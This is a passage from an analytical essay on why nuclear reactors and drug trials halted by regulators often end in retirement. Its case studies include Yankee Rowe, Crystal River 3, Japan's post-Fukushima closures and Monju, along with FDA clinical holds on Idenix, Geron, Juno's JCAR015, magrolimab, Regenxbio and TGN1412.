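Rod Adams, a nuclear advocate and former naval engineer officer, blamed Edison for asking permission at all. Adams (2013), in *Don't blame NRC uncertainty for San Onofre retirement*, pointed to a letter of 13 March 2012 in which the NRC's chairman told a senator that Edison did not need NRC approval to restart. Ten days later Edison promised to present its findings to the NRC before starting Unit 2, and the confirmatory action letter made that promise a condition. Adams thought Edison could have plugged the worn tubes and restarted both reactors by mid-March for less than $50 million. He also noted that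 the leak was about half the size that required operators to act, and that the highest dose anyone could have received was a tiny fraction of a millirem.

His case is much stronger for Unit 2 than for Unit 3, where tubes were failing pressure tests in the month he would have restarted it. Edison later concluded that Unit 2 could run safely at full power for another eleven months, but only after a year of study. In March 2012 the company did not yet know why the tubes in an identical design had worn out.

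Edison told Adams that its commitment was voluntary, but that the NRC could have imposed stricter measures if the company had broken it. The NRC could also have ordered a shutdown if Edison had never made the commitment. By volunteering, Edison gave up control of the restart date before it knew how long the review would take or what the reactor would be worth by the end. Edison probably could not have kept that control for long, but it might have asked for a timetable in return.

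## Reactors retired over the cost of repair, proof or new standards

San Onofre's owner faced both a damaged plant and a demand for proof that it was safe, so it is hard to say which one closed it. Elsewhere, the largest cost was clearly proof at Yankee Rowe in Massachusetts and repair at Crystal River 3 in Florida. In Japan, owners retired eleven reactors after the safety standards changed.

### Yankee Rowe: a vessel with missing evidence

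Yankee Rowe began commercial operation in 1961 and produced 185 megawatts, roughly a sixth of a large reactor's output. Its owner, Yankee Atomic Electric Company, belonged to ten New England utilities and held a licence that ran until July 2000. The plant was one of two test cases for a new process that would let American reactors run past 40 years. The preparations drew attention to the reactor vessel, the steel container that holds the nuclear fuel.

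While a reactor runs, neutrons from the fuel strike the vessel and gradually make its steel brittle. This matters little in normal operation, because hot steel is tough, but it can be dangerous in an accident. *Yankee Rowe and Reactor Vessel Safety* (Lochbaum, 2018) explains that if a pipe breaks, emergency pumps may pour in water as cool as 40°F against steel that was above 500°F a moment before. The inner face of the wall cools, but the hot metal behind it keeps it from shrinking freely. If the vessel is still under pressure, a small flaw can then grow into a crack. Most safety equipment in a nuclear plant has a backup, but the vessel has none, and water could drain from a broken one faster than the pumps could replace it.

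Owners normally track embrittlement by testing small specimens of the vessel's steel kept inside the reactor. Nuclear Engineering International's *How Calvert Cliffs is dealing with the PV embrittlement issue* notes that the specimens are closer to the fuel than the vessel wall is, so they age faster and show the wall's future condition. Yankee Rowe had no specimens left after 1965, when workers removed them all after vibration had shaken two loose, and the company had to rely on specimens from a Belgian reactor. The steel also had unusually large grains, which the standard formulas did not cover, and the exact chemistry of the welds was uncertain. ANS Nuclear Cafe's *A Yankee Success Story in Pictures* (2017) adds that the plant predated the careful material records kept for later reactors.

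In August 1990, NRC staff judged that Yankee Rowe could safely run for one more fuel cycle, until about February 1992, according to an assessment the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1991) later sent to a worried local resident. Below a certain temperature, the vessel's steel is liable to snap instead of stretching, and NRC rules set a warning level of 270°F for that temperature. Yankee Atomic calculated that its vessel would still be under the warning level in 2000 and only slightly over it by 2020. The staff thought the true figure could already be well over it. They allowed the extra cycle mainly because an accident that would severely strain the vessel was unlikely.

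The staff wanted the company to do four things before the following start-up:

- develop a way of inspecting the welds, and the innermost inch of the steel plates around the fuel, for flaws
- cut samples from the main weld to find out what it was made of
- irradiate similar steel at two temperatures, with different nickel contents and heat treatments, to see how brittle it became
- put new specimens inside the vessel, in places where they would age quickly

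The work would only have shown the vessel's condition, not repaired it, and the results might have been bad.

Experts disagreed about how much was already known. Eleven days after the assessment, NRC engineer Pryor Randall wrote to the official who had signed it. He suggested that "perhaps it is time to quit being polite" in rejecting the company's estimates, and called some of its arguments sophistry. Oak Ridge National Laboratory checked the company's work independently and was milder. Its *Review of reactor pressure vessel evaluation report for Yankee Rowe Nuclear Power* identified minor errors and one significant difference in philosophy.

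### From a safe cycle to a shutdown

In June 1991 the Union of Concerned Scientists and a New England group petitioned the NRC to close the plant immediately. The commissioners found no undue risk and refused at the end of July. But they put the burden of proof on the owner, ruling that the reactor could not run past 15 April 1992 unless the company had resolved the uncertainties. Lochbaum, writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, ridicules the idea that a safe reactor would become unsafe 259 days later. The commissioners' position was more defensible than he allows, because a small yearly chance of failure adds up to less over nine months than over nine years, and the steel would keep getting more brittle.

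The commissioners also asked for a plan that would make vessel failure five to ten times less likely. Yankee Atomic submitted one in August and calculated that it would make failure twenty times less likely. NRC staff found that this result required the main coolant pumps, which mix the cold water with the hot, to work more than 99 percent of the time in an accident. The staff and the company both found that failure became twice as likely without the pumps. On 30 September the staff recommended a shutdown until the company could show that the vessel had adequate margins.

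Yankee Atomic shut the reactor down the next day, before the commissioners could meet to consider the recommendation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Yankee Rowe Shutting Plant; NRC Meeting Postponed* (1991) called the shutdown voluntary and said the plant could not restart without the commissioners' approval. At the end of October, the company gave up on an early restart so it could spend its resources on inspection, sampling and irradiation tests, according to the commission's *NRC Chairman Comments on Decision by Yankee Rowe Not to Seek Restart* (1991).

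The board voted unanimously to retire the plant on 26 February 1992. Yankee Atomic Electric Company's *Environmental Report for the Decommissioning of Yankee Nuclear Power Station* (1993) records that workers had finished removing the fuel twelve days earlier. Inspectors would have needed an empty vessel anyway, so the fuel removal doesn't show that the company had already decided to retire the plant.

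### Why $23 million was too much

Accounts of the closure often cite a figure of $23 million but differ on what it would have paid for. In the Roanoke Times' *Oldest U.S. Nuclear Plant Out for Good* (1992), a company spokesman gave it as the expected cost of six months of inspection and testing. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Aging Nuclear Power Plants* (1993), a study for the US Congress, reports that the owners expected satisfying the NRC about the vessel to cost at least that much, and possibly more because nobody had agreed on what would count as a demonstration. But *Town of Norwood, Massachusetts, Petitioner, v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (Tatel, 1996), a federal appeals court opinion, gives $23 million as the cost of extending the licence, with a new vessel costing another $50 million to $100 million. The first two versions come from the company and are probably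 right about the purpose, so it is safest to treat $23 million as the minimum cost of satisfying the NRC.

Even that minimum was a large expense for a plant this size. At its lifetime average of 74 percent of capacity, Yankee Rowe produced about 100,000 megawatt-hours a month. If it had restarted after six months of testing, it would have had about 94 months left, and the $23 million would have added about $2.40 to the cost of each megawatt-hour. For a 1,000-megawatt reactor with the same time left, it would have added about 45 cents.

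Yet the $2.40 per megawatt-hour for proof does not explain the closure. The company's study concluded that retiring the plant would save customers at least $116 million by 2000, or about $12 for each megawatt-hour it could still have produced. If the study included only the $23 million for proof, retiring the plant would still have saved at least $93 million had proof been free. New England was in a recession and had more generating capacity than it needed, much of it fuelled by cheap gas. The same spokesman called the plant "a victim of this recession", and in Deseret News' *Board decides to close oldest N plant in nation* he insisted that the company could have proved its case on safety. A company closing a plant under suspicion has reason to make such claims, but the estimated savings of $116 million support the economic one.

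Such an expensive plant may still have been running in September 1991 partly because its contract let Yankee Atomic charge all of its operating costs to the ten utilities that bought the power. Nothing forced the owner to compare the reactor with the alternatives until the halt did. The halt also removed the hope of running the plant for twenty more years after 2000, which had been the best argument for spending money on it.

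Connecticut Yankee, a sister plant, was also retired four years later. It stopped in July 1996 because of safety concerns, with a licence that ran to 2007. By December its owners had calculated that they could save about $100 million by dismantling it and buying power elsewhere. They too said that safety was not a factor in the decision, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Utility Pulls Plug on Second-Oldest U.S. Nuclear Power Plant* (1996).

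### Who paid for Yankee Rowe

Yankee Atomic had not recovered $48.4 million of its investment when it retired the plant, and it expected about $68.9 million in operating and maintenance costs after the shutdown. It asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity rates, to let it charge customers for both. The town of Norwood, which bought some of the power, objected to paying for a plant that no longer produced electricity.

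An administrative judge at FERC first allowed the company to recover 82.3 percent of both sums. The commissioners overruled him and allowed 100 percent. They relied on the contract, but they also reasoned that a utility that would lose its investment by closing a plant will keep it running until it has recovered the money, even where closing would be cheaper for customers. Tatel and his colleagues upheld full recovery in 1996, noting that the plant had served customers for three decades and that closing it saved those customers over $100 million. FERC allows owners to recover no more than half of their investment in plants they abandon before the plants ever run.

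The crossover formula counts retirement as zero, which is accurate only if the owner recovers its past investment whether or not the plant restarts. Under the administrative judge's division, retirement would have cost Yankee Atomic 17.7 percent of $117.3 million, or about $21 million. Unlike full recovery, that division would have given the company a reason to pursue any restart that lost its customers money but cost its own shareholders less than $21 million.

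Guaranteed recovery also takes away most of an owner's reason to fight for a worthwhile restart. A company that gets its money back either way has little to lose by giving up early, and it avoids the risk of a failed application. The return it earns in the meantime also matters, because too generous a return would reward the owner for having a closed plant on its books. FERC had cut Yankee Atomic's permitted return on equity from 12 percent to 10.75 percent, although its own analysis pointed to 9.86 percent. The court sent that part back because a closed plant with guaranteed recovery carries much less risk.

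An owner that sells its power on the open market cannot bill customers for its remaining investment in a halted reactor. It must also pay the full cost of keeping the reactor during the halt, so it is likely to retire the reactor sooner than a regulated utility would.

### Crystal River 3: a wall that kept cracking

Crystal River 3, an 860-megawatt reactor on Florida's Gulf coast, shut down in September 2009 to refuel and replace its steam generators. The generators were too big for the doors, so workers had to cut a hole in the containment building, the thick concrete shell that would hold in radioactive material after an accident. Hundreds of steel cables, called tendons, run through the concrete and squeeze it so that it can withstand pressure from inside. Workers slackened some of the tendons before cutting.

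That October they discovered that a layer of concrete had separated from the rest of the wall, parallel to its surface. The owner, Progress Energy, spent 2010 repairing the damage. In March 2011, as workers were tightening the tendons again, the concrete separated in another section, and engineers later found more damage elsewhere. By then nobody could be sure that tightening the tendons after another repair would not break the wall again.

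In 2011 Progress estimated that the repair would cost $900 million to $1.3 billion. Duke Energy, which took over Progress in 2012, had an engineering firm review the plan. The firm's main estimate was $1.49 billion and 35 months, with a worst case of $3.43 billion and 96 months. Duke retired the reactor in February 2013. Its insurer agreed to pay $835 million in total, slightly less than the lowest repair estimate and little more than half of the engineering firm's main estimate.

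On the main estimate, the reactor would have restarted in about January 2016, eleven months before its licence was due to expire in December. The repair would have cost about $240 for each megawatt-hour the reactor could have produced in that time at 90 percent of capacity, several times the market price of power. On the worst estimate, the work would have finished more than four years after the licence expired.

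Progress had applied in 2008 to extend the licence by twenty years, and the case for repair depended on that extension. With a licence to 2036, the main estimate of the repair cost works out at between $10 and $11 per megawatt-hour, and the worst at about $32, before interest, fuel or wages. Duke might have been able to bear the lower cost, but it would have had to start spending before it knew which estimate was right, and natural gas was cheap.

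This was probably not a regulatory halt, because the NRC did not order the shutdown and the damage happened while the reactor was already off. But the licence required a sound containment, so Duke could not restart the reactor until it had repaired the containment to the NRC's satisfaction. The case does resemble a regulatory halt in how it ended, because Duke gave up even though no regulator had refused a restart.

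In *Renaissance in Reverse*, Cooper (2013) attributes the retirements of Crystal River 3 and San Onofre to the excessive cost of repairs. Cooper, a longstanding critic of nuclear economics, argues that cheap gas and rising operating costs had left old reactors so weak financially that any mishap could close them. He named about three dozen plants at risk. Most were still running ten years later, so he overstated their fragility, but his distinction between the event that stops a reactor and the financial weakness that keeps it stopped is useful.

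The Office of Technology Assessment reports that the owner of the Trojan plant in Oregon had decided in 1992 to close it in 1996 instead of spending about $200 million on new steam generators. That November a tube leaked. It was unclear how the NRC would treat tiny flaws in the other tubes, and the owner closed the plant in January 1993. Trojan was more than six times the size of Yankee Rowe, but its owner had already cut its remaining life to about four years, so even a favorable review would have gained little operating time.

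### Japan: refit or retire

After the Fukushima accident of March 2011, all of Japan's reactors gradually stopped. Tougher standards took effect in July 2013 and applied to existing plants, so owners had to refit each reactor and get approval from the new Nuclear Regulation Authority before restarting it. The refits included stronger protection against earthquakes and tsunamis, more backup power and cooling, fireproof cabling, and a separate control centre for use after a terrorist attack.

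By the end of 2019, owners had decided to retire 21 reactors. Six were at the wrecked Fukushima Daiichi plant and four at nearby Fukushima Daini, where the prefecture had demanded closure. The relevant cases here are the other eleven, which no accident had damaged beyond use: Mihama 1 and 2, Tsuruga 1, Shimane 1, Genkai 1 and 2, Ikata 1 and 2, Ohi 1 and 2, and Onagawa 1.

A refit typically cost between ¥100 billion and ¥200 billion per reactor (very roughly $1 billion to $2 billion). Much of that cost does not depend on the reactor's size, since a small plant also needs a sea wall and a control centre. Nine of the eleven produced less than 600 megawatts. Shikoku Electric put the refit of the 566-megawatt Ikata 1 at about ¥170 billion. Kansai Electric expected to spend about the same on Mihama 3, which is slightly older but produces 826 megawatts, and went ahead.

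The eleven reactors were also old, between 34 and 45 years at retirement. Japan had introduced a 40-year limit on operation, with one possible extension of up to 20 years. Ikata 1 would have reached the limit in September 2017, about a year and a half after Shikoku Electric announced its retirement and probably before the refit was complete. The owner would therefore have needed approval for both the refit and an extension, which made p lower than the chance of getting either approval alone.

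Kansai Electric retired Ohi 1 and 2, even though each produced 1,175 megawatts, after concluding that the extra equipment would leave too little room to work inside their containment buildings. These were unusually cramped and used baskets of ice to condense steam after an accident. Lack of space also counted against Onagawa 1 and Genkai 2. In each of these cases the owner had other reactors to spend its money and engineers on, so retiring one unit did not mean leaving nuclear power.

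### Monju: an operator the regulator no longer trusted

Monju, a 280-megawatt prototype on the Japan Sea coast, was a fast reactor, a type that can produce more plutonium fuel than it consumes. Its coolant was liquid sodium, which burns on contact with air. The reactor first supplied electricity in August 1995. That December, sodium leaked and caught fire, and the state-owned operator hid video of the damage. Monju did not restart until May 2010. Three months later, a three-tonne piece of fuel-handling equipment fell into the reactor vessel, and the reactor never ran again.

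The regulator's decisive objection was to Monju's operator, which inspectors learned in 2012 had missed checks on nearly 10,000 pieces of equipment. In May 2013 the Nuclear Regulation Authority told the operator to stop preparing for a restart, and in November 2015 it advised the government to find a replacement. The government found none. It estimated that returning the reactor to service would take about eight years and cost more than ¥540 billion, and in December 2016 it chose to dismantle Monju at a cost of about ¥375 billion.

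The government would have had to dismantle the reactor eventually either way, so those two sums are not true alternatives. The comparison still favoured retirement because Monju sold little electricity, cost about ¥20 billion a year to keep idle, and had run for only about 250 days in more than two decades.

### Where a milder standard could have mattered

The table gives the inputs of the crossover formula for each case. No owner published a full set, so some entries are judgements.

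| Input | Yankee Rowe | Crystal River 3 | Eleven Japanese units | Monju |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly gain, v | Negative, by the owner's study | Reduced by cheap gas | Positive, but small for most units | Little or none |
| Remaining life, L | 8 years | 4 years, or 24 with renewal | 0 to 6 years, or up to 20 more with an extension | No fixed end |
| Delay, d | At least 6 months | 35 to 96 months | Several years | About 8 years |
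| Chance of permission, p | Unclear, with no agreed test | Unclear, after one failed repair | Reduced by the need for two approvals | Low under the same operator |
| Repair and proof, F + E | At least $23m, nearly all proof | $1.49bn to $3.43bn, nearly all repair | ¥100bn to ¥200bn each | Over ¥540bn |

Crystal River 3 is the clearest case where a milder standard would not have helped. Layers of concrete in its containment wall had separated, and no regulator was likely to accept a containment that might fail in an accident. A faster review would have saved Duke little, because most of the delay came from construction. Easier technical rules would not have helped Monju either, because it lacked a competent operator.

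Whether relaxing the NRC's demands would have kept Yankee Rowe open depends on when the NRC did it. If it had accepted the company's analysis in September 1991, the reactor would probably have kept running for a while, since the contract covered its costs and no one was asking whether it should close. By February 1992 the owner had compared keeping the reactor open with closing it, and waiving the tests would have saved $23 million against a shortfall of at least $116 million. A clearer standard might have helped more than a milder one, but only if the owner had known what evidence it would need years earlier, while there was still time to put new specimens in the vessel. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the NRC reviewed and revised its vessel rules after the plant that exposed the problem had closed.

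A milder standard would most plausibly have changed the outcome for the Japanese units, because the new standards created most of the cost. The most likely candidates are the youngest units, Onagawa 1, Ikata 2 and Genkai 2, which were under or just over 30 years old when they last had permission to run without a refit. Each could have expected years of further service. Tsuruga 1 and Mihama 1 were already near the end of their planned operation before the Fukushima accident, so cheaper rules would have given them little extra time. Even with a lower refit bill, owners would still have had to win over local governments and, in some places, the courts. The regulator also had a strong reason for its demands, since Fukushima Daiichi had met the old standards.

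## Clinical trials that never resumed after a hold

Many companies that test new drugs have no approved product to sell and pay for trials with investors' money, whereas a utility that retires a reactor usually has other plants and paying customers. During a clinical hold, a drug company may run out of money or decide that another project is a better investment. It may then abandon the trial while the hold is still formally open and the FDA is still willing to consider a response.

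### Why sponsors run out of time

The US National Institutes of Health guide *Responding to a Clinical Hold* warns that a hold can greatly lengthen a drug's development and raise its cost, which is particularly hard on young biotechnology companies. Suppose a company has $60 million and its trial needs another 18 months at $4 million a month, or $72 million, so it has to raise $12 million. The FDA then halts the trial for a year, during which the company spends $3 million a month on staff, safety tests and its reply. When the trial resumes, the company has $24 million left and still needs $72 million, so it has to raise $48 million, four times as much as before, from investors who have just heard about a safety problem. If its share price has fallen by 30 percent, it must sell 43 percent more shares to raise the same sum.

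The crossover formula misses this problem because it assumes the owner can pay. A company can run out of cash well before its crossover point, even when its drug is still worth testing. In principle, new investors should then fund the company, but they can't easily tell a sound drug from a dangerous one while the safety question is open.

A hold uses up a drug's patent term, much as a shutdown uses up a reactor's licence. A US patent generally lasts 20 years from the application, and companies usually apply before they test a drug in people. The law can restore up to five years of the time lost to testing and review, but often not all of it. Before any restoration, a two-year hold would cut seven years of protected sales to five, and the lost years come at the end, when sales are often highest.

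The chance of success is also lower than for a reactor, because a resumed trial may still fail, whereas the operator of a restarted reactor can sell power at once. If the FDA has a 0.8 chance of lifting the hold and then a 0.3 chance of approving the drug, the chance of any sales is only 0.24.

During a hold, people with advanced cancer may join another trial or die, and hospitals can give the trial's nurses and beds to other studies. Patients who stop taking the drug leave gaps in the data, so the NIH guide advises sponsors to find out quickly whether people already in the trial may continue.

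Finally, the sponsor may not know how many rounds of questions lie ahead, because each written reply to the FDA can bring new objections. Marc Scheineson, a lawyer and former FDA official, said in Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023) that some trials never come off hold after three, four or five rounds. He was talking about trials that the FDA stops before they begin, and he thought the agency was demanding something like a small approval application just to allow more tests. Peter Marks, who then ran the FDA centre responsible for gene and cell therapies, pointed instead to inexperienced sponsors and applications with key information missing, though he also mentioned his own staff's workload. Both explanations are plausible, and either way the sponsor is like the invented reactor owner who learns of the delay one year at a time.

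### Idenix: a risk found in another company's drug

Idenix Pharmaceuticals, based in Massachusetts, was developing IDX184, a nucleotide inhibitor for hepatitis C. Drugs of this type imitate a building block of the virus's genetic material, and when the virus uses the imitation, it can't finish copying itself. The danger is that human cells may use it too.

In August 2012 the FDA placed a partial hold on IDX184 and a full hold on a newer Idenix drug, IDX19368, which no patient had yet taken. It did so because patients taking a third drug, Bristol-Myers Squibb's BMS-986094, had suffered serious heart problems. Idenix's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2012, explains that all three drugs imitated the same building block, guanosine.

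Idenix therefore had to show that its drugs did not share a danger found in another company's. It had given IDX184 to 67 patients in its latest trial and reported no severe heart damage. *Setbacks for Hepatitis C Drugs in Clinical Trials* mentions some heart side effects in patients who took IDX184 with standard hepatitis drugs, but none that the FDA had linked directly to IDX184.

Even if none of the 67 patients had been harmed, that would have been weak evidence of safety. A common statistical rule is that if none of n patients suffers a harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. For 67 patients that is 4.5 percent, or one in 22. Idenix would have needed about 300 unharmed patients to rule out a rate above one in 100. More patient data would have been the most direct evidence that could have ended the hold, but BioCentury's *Idenix falls on partial clinical hold* (2012) reported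 that the company could not enrol new patients or start more trials under it.

Idenix turned to heart measurements from its existing patients, cell experiments and animal studies, and sent the FDA its reply on IDX184 in December. In February 2013 the FDA kept both drugs on hold because of "unresolved concerns" about heart damage. Idenix dropped both drugs that month but agreed to check the trial patients' hearts twice more.

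Later research suggests that Idenix had a reasonable case but probably could not have proved it in four months. *Role of Mitochondrial RNA Polymerase in the Toxicity of Nucleotide Inhibitors* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2016) compared several drugs of this kind. IDX184 and BMS-986094 turn into the same active molecule inside cells. Yet BMS-986094 halved the viability of rat heart cells at less than one micromolar, a very low concentration, while IDX184 did little harm to the human cells tested. The two drugs' effects on a protein that cells need to produce energy differed about a hundredfold.

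The likely reason is that the cells converted little IDX184 into its active form. This supports Idenix's claim that the drugs differed but doesn't settle it, because cells in a patient's heart might convert more. Feng and colleagues also found that ordinary cell tests predicted poorly which of these drugs would harm patients. They disputed another team's conclusion about how BMS-986094 had damaged hearts, so more than three years after the hold, scientists still disagreed about the mechanism that Idenix had needed to rule out. They all worked for Gilead, which sold a competing drug, so they had no obvious reason to favor IDX184.

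The FDA had put IDX184 on hold once before, in September 2010, after three volunteers suffered liver injuries in a study that combined it with another Idenix drug, IDX320. Idenix blamed IDX320 and stopped developing it. The FDA then allowed a limited trial of IDX184, reviewed early results from 31 patients and lifted the last restrictions in February 2012, 17 months after the hold began. In the second hold, Idenix could not remove the suspected cause and keep IDX184, because the suspected cause was the active molecule itself.

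Idenix did not stop for lack of money. Idenix (2013) reported $230.8 million in cash at the end of 2012, enough to last at least into the second half of 2014. In August 2012 the company had sold 25.3 million shares for $190.5 million after costs, or about $7.50 each. The share price fell 30 percent in a day to $5.84 when the hold on IDX184 became public that month, so the company was probably lucky enough to have sold first. At the lower price, the same shares would have raised about $148 million at most.

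Idenix spent its money on a different type of hepatitis drug and on new nucleotides that imitated uridine instead of guanosine, but it still faced safety questions. In June 2013 the FDA asked for more laboratory and animal data before Idenix could test one of the new compounds in people, and the company's shares fell another 31 percent, according to BioCentury's *Idenix falls on delay for preclinical HCV compound*. Idenix did not disclose the details, so it is unclear whether the FDA had the same concern about this compound as about the earlier ones.

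### Geron: permission without enough money

Geron, a Californian company, ran the first trial of a treatment made from human embryonic stem cells. It injected the cells into people with recent spinal cord injuries, hoping to restore some movement or feeling. The FDA lifted its hold on the trial in 2010, but Geron abandoned it in November 2011.

Geron's stem cell trial shows that financial reasons alone can end a trial, since the regulator had already allowed it to proceed. In Drug Discovery News' *Geron discontinues stem cell work to focus on oncology*, chief executive John Scarlett insisted that the decision had nothing to do with the treatment's potential or with controversy over embryonic stem cells. Geron's cancer drugs were much further along, and the company expected that dropping the stem cell work would let it reach important results on those drugs without raising more capital.

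"Lack of funds" is still a slightly misleading description. California's stem cell agency, CIRM, had agreed to lend Geron $25 million for the trial. Geron had drawn only $6.42 million, which it repaid with interest on the day it announced the closure, according to CIRM's *Geron discontinues stem cell program*. But Geron would have had to repay anything more it borrowed, and the trial was only one part of its stem cell work. The trial was also going slowly. Geron had enrolled only two of the ten planned patients by May 2011, the biotechnology writer Patricia Dimond reported. Geron could probably have continued the trial, but only by giving up or delaying something it valued more.

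The crossover formula counts retirement as worth zero, which is wrong for an owner in this position. If retirement frees money and staff for another project worth A, and the owner cannot afford both, the crossover point becomes

d* = (p·v·L − F − E − A) / (p·v + k)

For the invented reactor in the first section, an alternative worth $300 million would cut the crossover point from about 24 months to 13. A halt is therefore more likely to end in retirement when the owner has a good alternative, even if the halted product is no worse than before.

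The FDA may still share some responsibility. A company uses up money while it waits for a hold to lift, and a delayed trial may need new funding in a year when money is difficult to raise. Scarlett cited capital scarcity when he closed the programme. It is hard to say how much difference an earlier start would have made.

Geron wound down the programme in a way that allowed another company to revive it. It stopped enrolling patients but continued to follow those it had treated, and it kept a core group of staff until mid-2012 to help transfer the work, according to Technology Networks' *Geron to Focus on its Novel Cancer Programs*. Asterias Biotherapeutics took over the programme in 2013 and later tested the cells in new patients.

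### JCAR015: a quick restart, then a successor

In 2016 Juno Therapeutics was testing JCAR015 in adults whose acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, a fast-moving blood cancer, had returned or resisted treatment. JCAR015 was a CAR-T therapy, in which doctors take immune cells called T cells from the patient, the company alters them to attack the cancer, and doctors put them back. Juno hoped for FDA approval in 2017.

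In July 2016 the FDA halted the ROCKET trial after patients died of cerebral oedema, a swelling of the brain. Healio's *Juno Therapeutics halts development of JCAR015 for ALL* (2017) reports three deaths. MDedge, a medical news site, reports two, probably because it separately counts an earlier death that Juno did not consider clearly related to the treatment. Juno mainly blamed fludarabine, a chemotherapy drug it had added to prepare patients for the cells. After Juno removed fludarabine, the FDA lifted the hold and the trial soon resumed.

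In November two more patients developed cerebral oedema in the same week. Pharmaceutical Business Review reported that Juno voluntarily stopped the trial when one had died and doctors did not expect the other to recover. The second patient also died, and Juno ended development of JCAR015 in March 2017.

The conditions for restarting Juno's trial were easy to meet. The company had a plausible theory about the cause and a simple fix, but only treating more patients could show whether the theory was right. The licensing board at San Onofre had objected to Edison's plan for a similar test. After Juno's trial resumed, two more patients died. Requiring more proof in July might have prevented those deaths, but it would also have delayed treatment for people with few other options.

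The cause of the deaths mattered more than their number. Xconomy's *After Trial Deaths, Juno Pivots and Scraps Lead CAR-T Therapy* reports that 5 of 38 treated patients (13 percent) died from the treatment. Juno's chief executive called this roughly comparable with other CAR-T trials in similar patients, and bone-marrow transplants have a higher death rate in this group. But all five died of cerebral oedema, which was not publicly known to have caused deaths in competing programmes. After its first fix failed, Juno pointed to several causes, including the patients' earlier treatment, so it had no single cause to address.

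When JCAR015 was put on hold, Juno also had JCAR017, a newer therapy aimed at the same protein on cancer cells. If Juno had spent another year explaining the deaths in the JCAR015 trial, it would have been improving a product it already expected to replace. Scrip's *Three Deaths In Trial Mean Clinical Hold For Juno’s Lead CAR-T Therapy* links to a later report that Juno and its partner Celgene ended JCAR015 in favour of their newer therapies.

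The FDA approved the successor, JCAR017, in 2021, but for a type of lymphoma, so it did not directly replace what adults with leukaemia had lost. Juno did not mean to abandon these patients, since it had planned a new adult leukaemia trial for 2018 with a therapy closer to JCAR017.

### Magrolimab: the drug failed before the final hold

Magrolimab was an antibody meant to help the immune system destroy cancer cells. Gilead acquired it in 2020 by buying Forty Seven for $4.9 billion, according to Fierce Biotech's *Gilead ends blood cancer path for troubled CD47 med*. A company that could pay that much could also afford a few more months of tests, so a lack of money would not have made it abandon the drug.

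The FDA placed a partial hold on some magrolimab trials in January 2022 and lifted it that April. The trials continued, but the results were bad. Gilead first stopped a late-stage trial in patients with higher-risk myelodysplastic syndromes, a group of bone-marrow disorders. BioSpace's *Gilead Ends Late-Stage Trial for Magrolimab in Blood Cancer Treatment* reported that a planned analysis had found the trial futile, meaning it had almost no chance of showing a benefit.

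In February 2024 an independent committee reviewed another trial, in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. It again found that the trial was unlikely to show a benefit, and found more deaths among patients on magrolimab, mostly from infections and respiratory failure. On a single day, Gilead (2024) announced that it was ending that trial and the drug's development for blood cancers, and that the FDA had placed a full hold on all magrolimab studies in the two diseases. By then three late-stage trials had shown no benefit and a higher risk of death.

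The FDA never lifted this hold, but the hold made little difference to the outcome. In the crossover formula, v had fallen to zero or below, so even a very short delay would not have made a restart worthwhile. Reducing the burden of proof would not have helped either, because Gilead already had the evidence and it counted against the drug.

In the remaining trials, too, the sponsor acted before the FDA. Eight days later, Gilead (2024) said it had stopped enrolling patients in its solid tumour trials and that the FDA had then requested a partial hold. Patients who were benefiting could stay on the drug.

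In hindsight, the 2022 hold was too short, because a longer one would have exposed fewer patients to a harmful drug. But nobody knew then that the drug was harmful, and the trials that revealed the harm could not have done so while they were stopped. Regulators sometimes have to let a test continue to find out whether a product is dangerous.

### Regenxbio: evidence that takes years to appear

RGX-121, the US company Regenxbio's gene therapy for a rare inherited disease called Hunter syndrome, shows that a product's prospects can change within months. The FDA halted testing in January 2026 over safety concerns and also rejected Regenxbio's application to sell the therapy. By June the agency had reversed its position and let the company resubmit. *Regenxbio to resubmit gene therapy as FDA backtracks on another drug rejection* (Gardner, 2026) describes this as part of a wider effort to resolve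 rejections that seemed to contradict earlier agreements with drugmakers.

Two months later the FDA imposed another hold. Scans had found masses on the spines of five patients who had received RGX-121 about three to six years earlier. None of the five has symptoms, and the company considers the masses probably benign, according to *Safety concerns spur FDA to again halt testing of Regenxbio gene therapy* (Alvarado, 2026). As of late August 2026 the hold was in force, and Regenxbio did not expect to resubmit its application soon because it needed longer follow-up, according to *FDA clinical hold on REGENXBIO's RGX-121 for MPS II* (secwatch.observer, 2026), an automated summary of the company's securities filing.

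If such masses take years to appear, Regenxbio can't get a quick answer by spending more money. It can study the five patients closely, but a clean scan one year after treatment is weak evidence that a scan in year four will also be clean. Yankee Rowe's owner had a similar problem with its missing steel specimens.

Regenxbio has one advantage over Idenix, which is that evidence keeps accumulating during its hold. Doctors can't remove a gene therapy from a patient, so they continue to examine the people who have already received it. Keeping open the option to resume the trial therefore has some value, but whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how long the FDA wants doctors to follow patients.

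The hold has not stopped Regenxbio's other work. In August it still planned to apply that quarter for approval of a therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, and expected late-stage results for an eye treatment by the end of the year. In November 2019 Regenxbio had sued the FDA over earlier holds on its eye treatment, arguing that the agency had given no warning and no reasoned explanation. The FDA lifted the hold in January 2020, Pink Sheet reports, and the large drugmaker AbbVie became a partner the following year. The timing doesn't prove the lawsuit worked, because Regenxbio may also have answered the FDA's questions.

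### TGN1412: an antibody that outlived its maker

On 13 March 2006, six healthy men in London became the first people to receive TGN1412, an antibody made by the German company TeGenero. It was supposed to help people with autoimmune diseases by activating regulatory T cells, which restrain the immune system. Instead, it caused a severe immune reaction throughout the body, and all six men were in intensive care within 16 hours. Their organs had begun to fail, but *Cancer immunotherapy trials* reports that they all survived.

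Britain's medicines regulator suspended the trial, and by July, about four months later, TeGenero had filed for insolvency, before a restart became a serious question. *Firm involved in drug trial fiasco files for bankruptcy* (Dyer, 2006) quotes the company's statement that the reactions had "made it impossible to attract the investment necessary" to continue. Scientists needed about six years to work out why the animal tests had failed to predict the reactions, so even an investor who believed in the antibody would have had to fund years of research before the company had anything to show a regulator.

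The dose was part of the explanation. According to later calculations cited by the medical news site the limbic, the first dose was enough to occupy about 90 percent of the antibody's targets in the body. The monkeys in the safety tests had also been a poor guide, because their immune cells differ from human ones in small but important ways.

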